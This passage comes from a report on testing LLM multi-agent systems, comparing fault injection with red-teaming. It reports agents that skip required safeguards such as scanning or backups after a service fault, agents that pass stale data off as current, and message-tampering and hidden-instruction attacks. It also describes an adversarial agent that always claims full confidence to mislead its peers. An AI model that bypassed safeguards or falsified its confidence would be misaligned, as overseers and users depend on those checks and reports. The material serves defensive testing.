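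An attacker can choose which part of a system to target as well as what to send. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines an attacker who can read and alter the messages reaching one agent in a group but can't change the agents themselves. In the main experiment, the attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time with every combination of task, goal and structure. Chains of agents were usually the most vulnerable, and pipelines also handled accidental faults badly.

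The attack's success depended heavily on which agent it targeted. When three agents discussed biology questions, the attacker succeeded in 44% of cases by altering messages to the second speaker and in 95% by altering messages to the third. In the software-writing system ChatDev, the attack never worked against two of the four positions tested. On one set of programming problems, it worked 53% and 60% of the time against the other two. An attacker who chose one of the four positions at random would therefore succeed about 28% of the time on those problems, compared with 60% for an attacker who knew the best position.

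He, Lin and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to the fixed goal and output it sets for each phase of work, which leave an agent less room to pass on something unexpected. The agents mostly used GPT-4o, so success rates might be quite different with current models.

### Random and targeted failures of a safeguard

A deliberately harmful fault can look ordinary. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a required safeguard, such as scanning a document before uploading it or backing up a file before changing it. They then made services fail temporarily, either at random or by targeting the one that provided the safeguard. None of the messages contained a malicious instruction. The danger was that an agent would look for another way to finish the task and skip the safeguard.

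| Condition | Runs in which the agent dropped the safeguard after a fault |
|---|---|
| Random faults | 9 of 247 (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 41 of 249 (16.5%) |

Part of the gap arises because agents encountered the two kinds of fault at different rates. A random fault may hit a service that is unrelated to the safeguard or that the agent never calls. An opponent benefits from avoiding such misses. However, the table doesn't show that agents react worse to a targeted fault once they encounter it. The agents also worked without the required protection in 33.5% of runs that had no fault, so many of them were unreliable even without interference.

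Ma and colleagues added software that checks, immediately before each sensitive action, whether the required protection is in place. This helped whatever the cause of the failure. In a separate experiment, agents broke the protection rules in 97 runs without the software and in none of the 576 runs scheduled with it. But blocking alone left many legitimate tasks unfinished. When safeguards failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if the software only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if it also gave the agent instructions for proceeding safely.

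### One test bench for faults and attacks

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested agents with both ordinary faults and attacks. Its tool records a run with working tools, then repeats it with a fault in one tool's reply or description. It offers 12 types of fault in three groups, with ten scenarios for each type. The researchers ran each scenario once with each of five configurations, which used four models in total, for 200 runs per group.

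| Group | Examples | What the agent had to do to pass | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout, error message, refused access | Report the problem without inventing a result | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Data quality | Stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty reply | Point out the defect | 95 of 200 (47.5%) |
| Security | Hidden instruction, planted false claim | Not act on the planted content or repeat it | 184 of 200 (92%) |

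In one data-quality scenario, the task is to give India's current population. The tool returns the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, with the year. Three of the five configurations presented this figure as current, although the population is now over 1.4 billion.

Different pass criteria make it unfair to compare the table's security and data-quality results, which seem to show that agents resist attacks much better than they handle bad data. An agent that overlooks a hidden instruction passes the security test, while one that overlooks an old date fails the data-quality test. The results of Llama 3.3, the weakest model, fit this explanation. It passed only 13 of 40 data-quality scenarios, the fewest of any configuration, but 38 of 40 security scenarios, the most.

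The attacks were also fixed in advance. An opponent who saw the first attempts fail would try others, so 92% is not an estimate of how well these agents would resist a determined attacker.

The gap between tool-execution and data-quality faults is easier to interpret, because the agent has to respond to the problem in both groups. It is consistent with ToolMaze, where agents handled announced errors much better than well-formed wrong replies. Still, Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. Small differences between agents also mean little, because Llama passed 77 of the 120 scenarios in the main comparison but only 72 in a later run of the same suite, before the researchers added any repair.

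The repairs the researchers then tried on Llama were quite specific. Retrying raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. On stale data, it passed 3 or 4 of 10 scenarios whichever repair they used. Its score against attempts to steal data stayed at 7 of 10, but none of the repairs addressed such attacks.

### Redundancy against accidents and opponents

Suppose the purchasing agent gets the count from two sources, each wrong 20% of the time, and acts only if they agree. If the errors are independent, both sources are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, and they will rarely give the same wrong number. An opponent who can alter both sources can make them agree on a wrong number every time. The 4% figure doesn't apply in that case, because the opponent chooses the errors.

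The second source still helps against an opponent who controls only one. How much it helps depends on how different the two break-ins would have to be, and it adds almost nothing if one stolen password opens both sources. The Byzantine voting schemes described earlier have a similar limit. Four agents can tolerate one malicious member, but an attacker who can take over one of four identical agents can probably take over the other three.

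Redundancy can fail without an adversary when the redundant sources share a cause of error. Two sources that are each wrong 20% of the time will both be wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if both take their counts from the same faulty database. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, use the same numbers to illustrate the problem and then measure it in language models that have to infer what a teammate is doing.

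| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One observer misreads a teammate | 32% | 11% |
| All three observers misread the same teammate | 16% | 9% |
| The same, if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

The stronger model made far fewer mistakes, but when one copy was wrong, the other two usually were too, so three copies gave little more protection than one.

Using different models reduces this problem only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from guessing. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

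Shared errors also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong tended to pick the same option and could outvote those that were right.

The correction for repeated test runs also applies to votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses it to calculate that, if errors have an average correlation of 0.3, eight attempts by a model count as only 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) ≈ 2.6 independent votes.

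A tester who corrupts one source at a time will miss this weakness. To test for a shared cause, the tester should put the same wrong count into both at once. An opponent who controlled both sources would do this, but a fault in their common database would have the same effect, so the case also belongs in an ordinary fault model.

### Separate standards for safety and security in cars

The car industry has separate standards for accidents and attacks. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, and ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, covers security. Model Engineering Solutions' *Differences and synergies between functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity* describes the risks covered by the security standard as those from unauthorized actions.

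For the wheel-speed message, safety engineers would check that the brake controller detects damaged, repeated and missing messages. Security engineers would ask who could send a false one. They might add an authentication code, which resembles a checksum but requires a secret key to calculate. The code stops a forger who doesn't have the key, but it doesn't help if the sensor is faulty, because the wheel computer will attach a valid code to the wrong speed.

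One argument for separate standards is that past frequency helps predict faults but is a poor guide to attacks. Engineers can measure how often a cable breaks, and next year's rate will probably be similar. An attack that nobody knows about today may work on every car of a model tomorrow, so security work has to continue after the cars are sold. The two fields also require different skills. Skoglund and colleagues, writing about automated driving, note that safety engineers lack experience with security and security engineers lack experience with safety.

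The same lack of experience is a reason not to keep the two groups apart, because measures from one field can cause problems in the other. Suppose a security rule blocks any computer that sends several messages with invalid codes. A damaged cable could then cause the brake controller to block a healthy wheel computer. Both teams might miss this problem if the safety team doesn't know about the rule and the security team hasn't considered damaged cables. Fraunhofer AISEC warns of similar gaps between a company's divisions. For example, software updates can have a weakness if production, the update servers and the vehicle's own checks don't fit together.

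ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to set up communication channels between cybersecurity and related disciplines such as functional safety. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 asks engineers to consider how safety and security affect each other, but Skoglund and colleagues found little guidance on how to do this. In *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a mailing-list post written when ISO/SAE 21434 was still a draft, Ward mentions an annex that lists points where the safety and security processes could meet, but says the draft still lacked the detailed examples in an older guide.

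*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* extends STPA, the hazard analysis that Google's slides applied to a banking agent, so that engineers look for hazards and threats together and derive safety and security requirements from the same analysis. The researchers tried this on an emergency braking system. Their method covers the early design phase, and teams can still test for accidents and attacks separately afterwards. That division seems sensible for agents too, since a joint analysis can catch conflicts between safeguards, while separate test results keep readers from mistaking an average for a worst case.

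### Where the methods overlap

Fuzzing doesn't fit well under either fault injection or adversarial red-teaming. A fuzzer has no harmful goal, but it also doesn't choose inputs in proportion to how often real faults occur. Many fuzzers adapt by keeping inputs that reach new parts of a program and changing them further. The share of inputs that cause a crash therefore estimates neither the average failure rate nor the worst case. A developer can treat a crash as a robustness bug, and an attacker may be able to exploit the same bug to gain access.

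Byzantine faults include malicious behavior, because the definition allows a faulty member to do anything. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) divides Byzantine agents into faulty ones, which follow the rules but make mistakes, and adversarial ones, which may break the rules at will. The other agents can't tell which kind they are dealing with.

One experiment combined four strong agents, two weak ones that made honest mistakes, and one adversarial agent. An earlier method gives more weight to agents that report high confidence. This can work if the agents report honestly, but the adversarial agent always claimed full confidence. With this method, on 30 commonsense questions and with all the agents connected to one another, their average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% as they exchanged answers. When each agent instead judged the others' answers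 for itself, average accuracy stayed at 69.5%. Because every run included both weak and adversarial agents, the experiment doesn't show how much each type contributed to the drop.

Guided fault injection behaves like an opponent without intent. DriveFI looked for the moments when a single fault would make a self-driving car crash, and lineage-driven fault injection looks for combinations of failures that block every route to success. Both search for

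max L(x), over all x in F,

where F is the set of faults in the tester's model. A red team searches the set A, which may include a persuasive lie that no broken component would ever produce. F may in turn include faults that a particular opponent can't cause, such as a cracked circuit board in a computer that the opponent can reach only through the internet. A guided search can therefore find a worse case than a red team does, and neither replaces the other.

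### What each method tends to miss

Red-teamers are likely to overlook failures from which nobody would profit. Few opponents would bother to cut off the second half of a stock message, deliver a confirmation two minutes late, or add a delay that grows by a millisecond per message. Yet in the experiments on messages between agents, most of the classified failures caused by partial content occurred without a warning. Iannillo points out that tests with hostile prompts don't cover failures that arise in an agent's tools, memory and control loop. For example, an agent that refuses every malicious request could still place an order twice because the network was slow.

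Fault injection tends to miss inputs that someone has to design. A list of lost, late and altered messages won't contain a polite note, supposedly from the finance department, asking the purchasing agent to pay a new account. It will rarely contain a series of messages that are each acceptable but together lead the agent to a harmful action. Random corruption would take impractically long to produce either.

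Both methods can miss the 50 runs in which Ma and colleagues' agents dropped a safeguard after a fault. The agent still completed the task in 39 of them, so a fault injection test that checked only for completion would have passed those 39. A red team that checked only whether agents obeyed malicious instructions would have found nothing, because the runs contained no such instructions. To catch this failure, a tester has to disable a safeguard with an ordinary fault and then check whether the agent went ahead without it.
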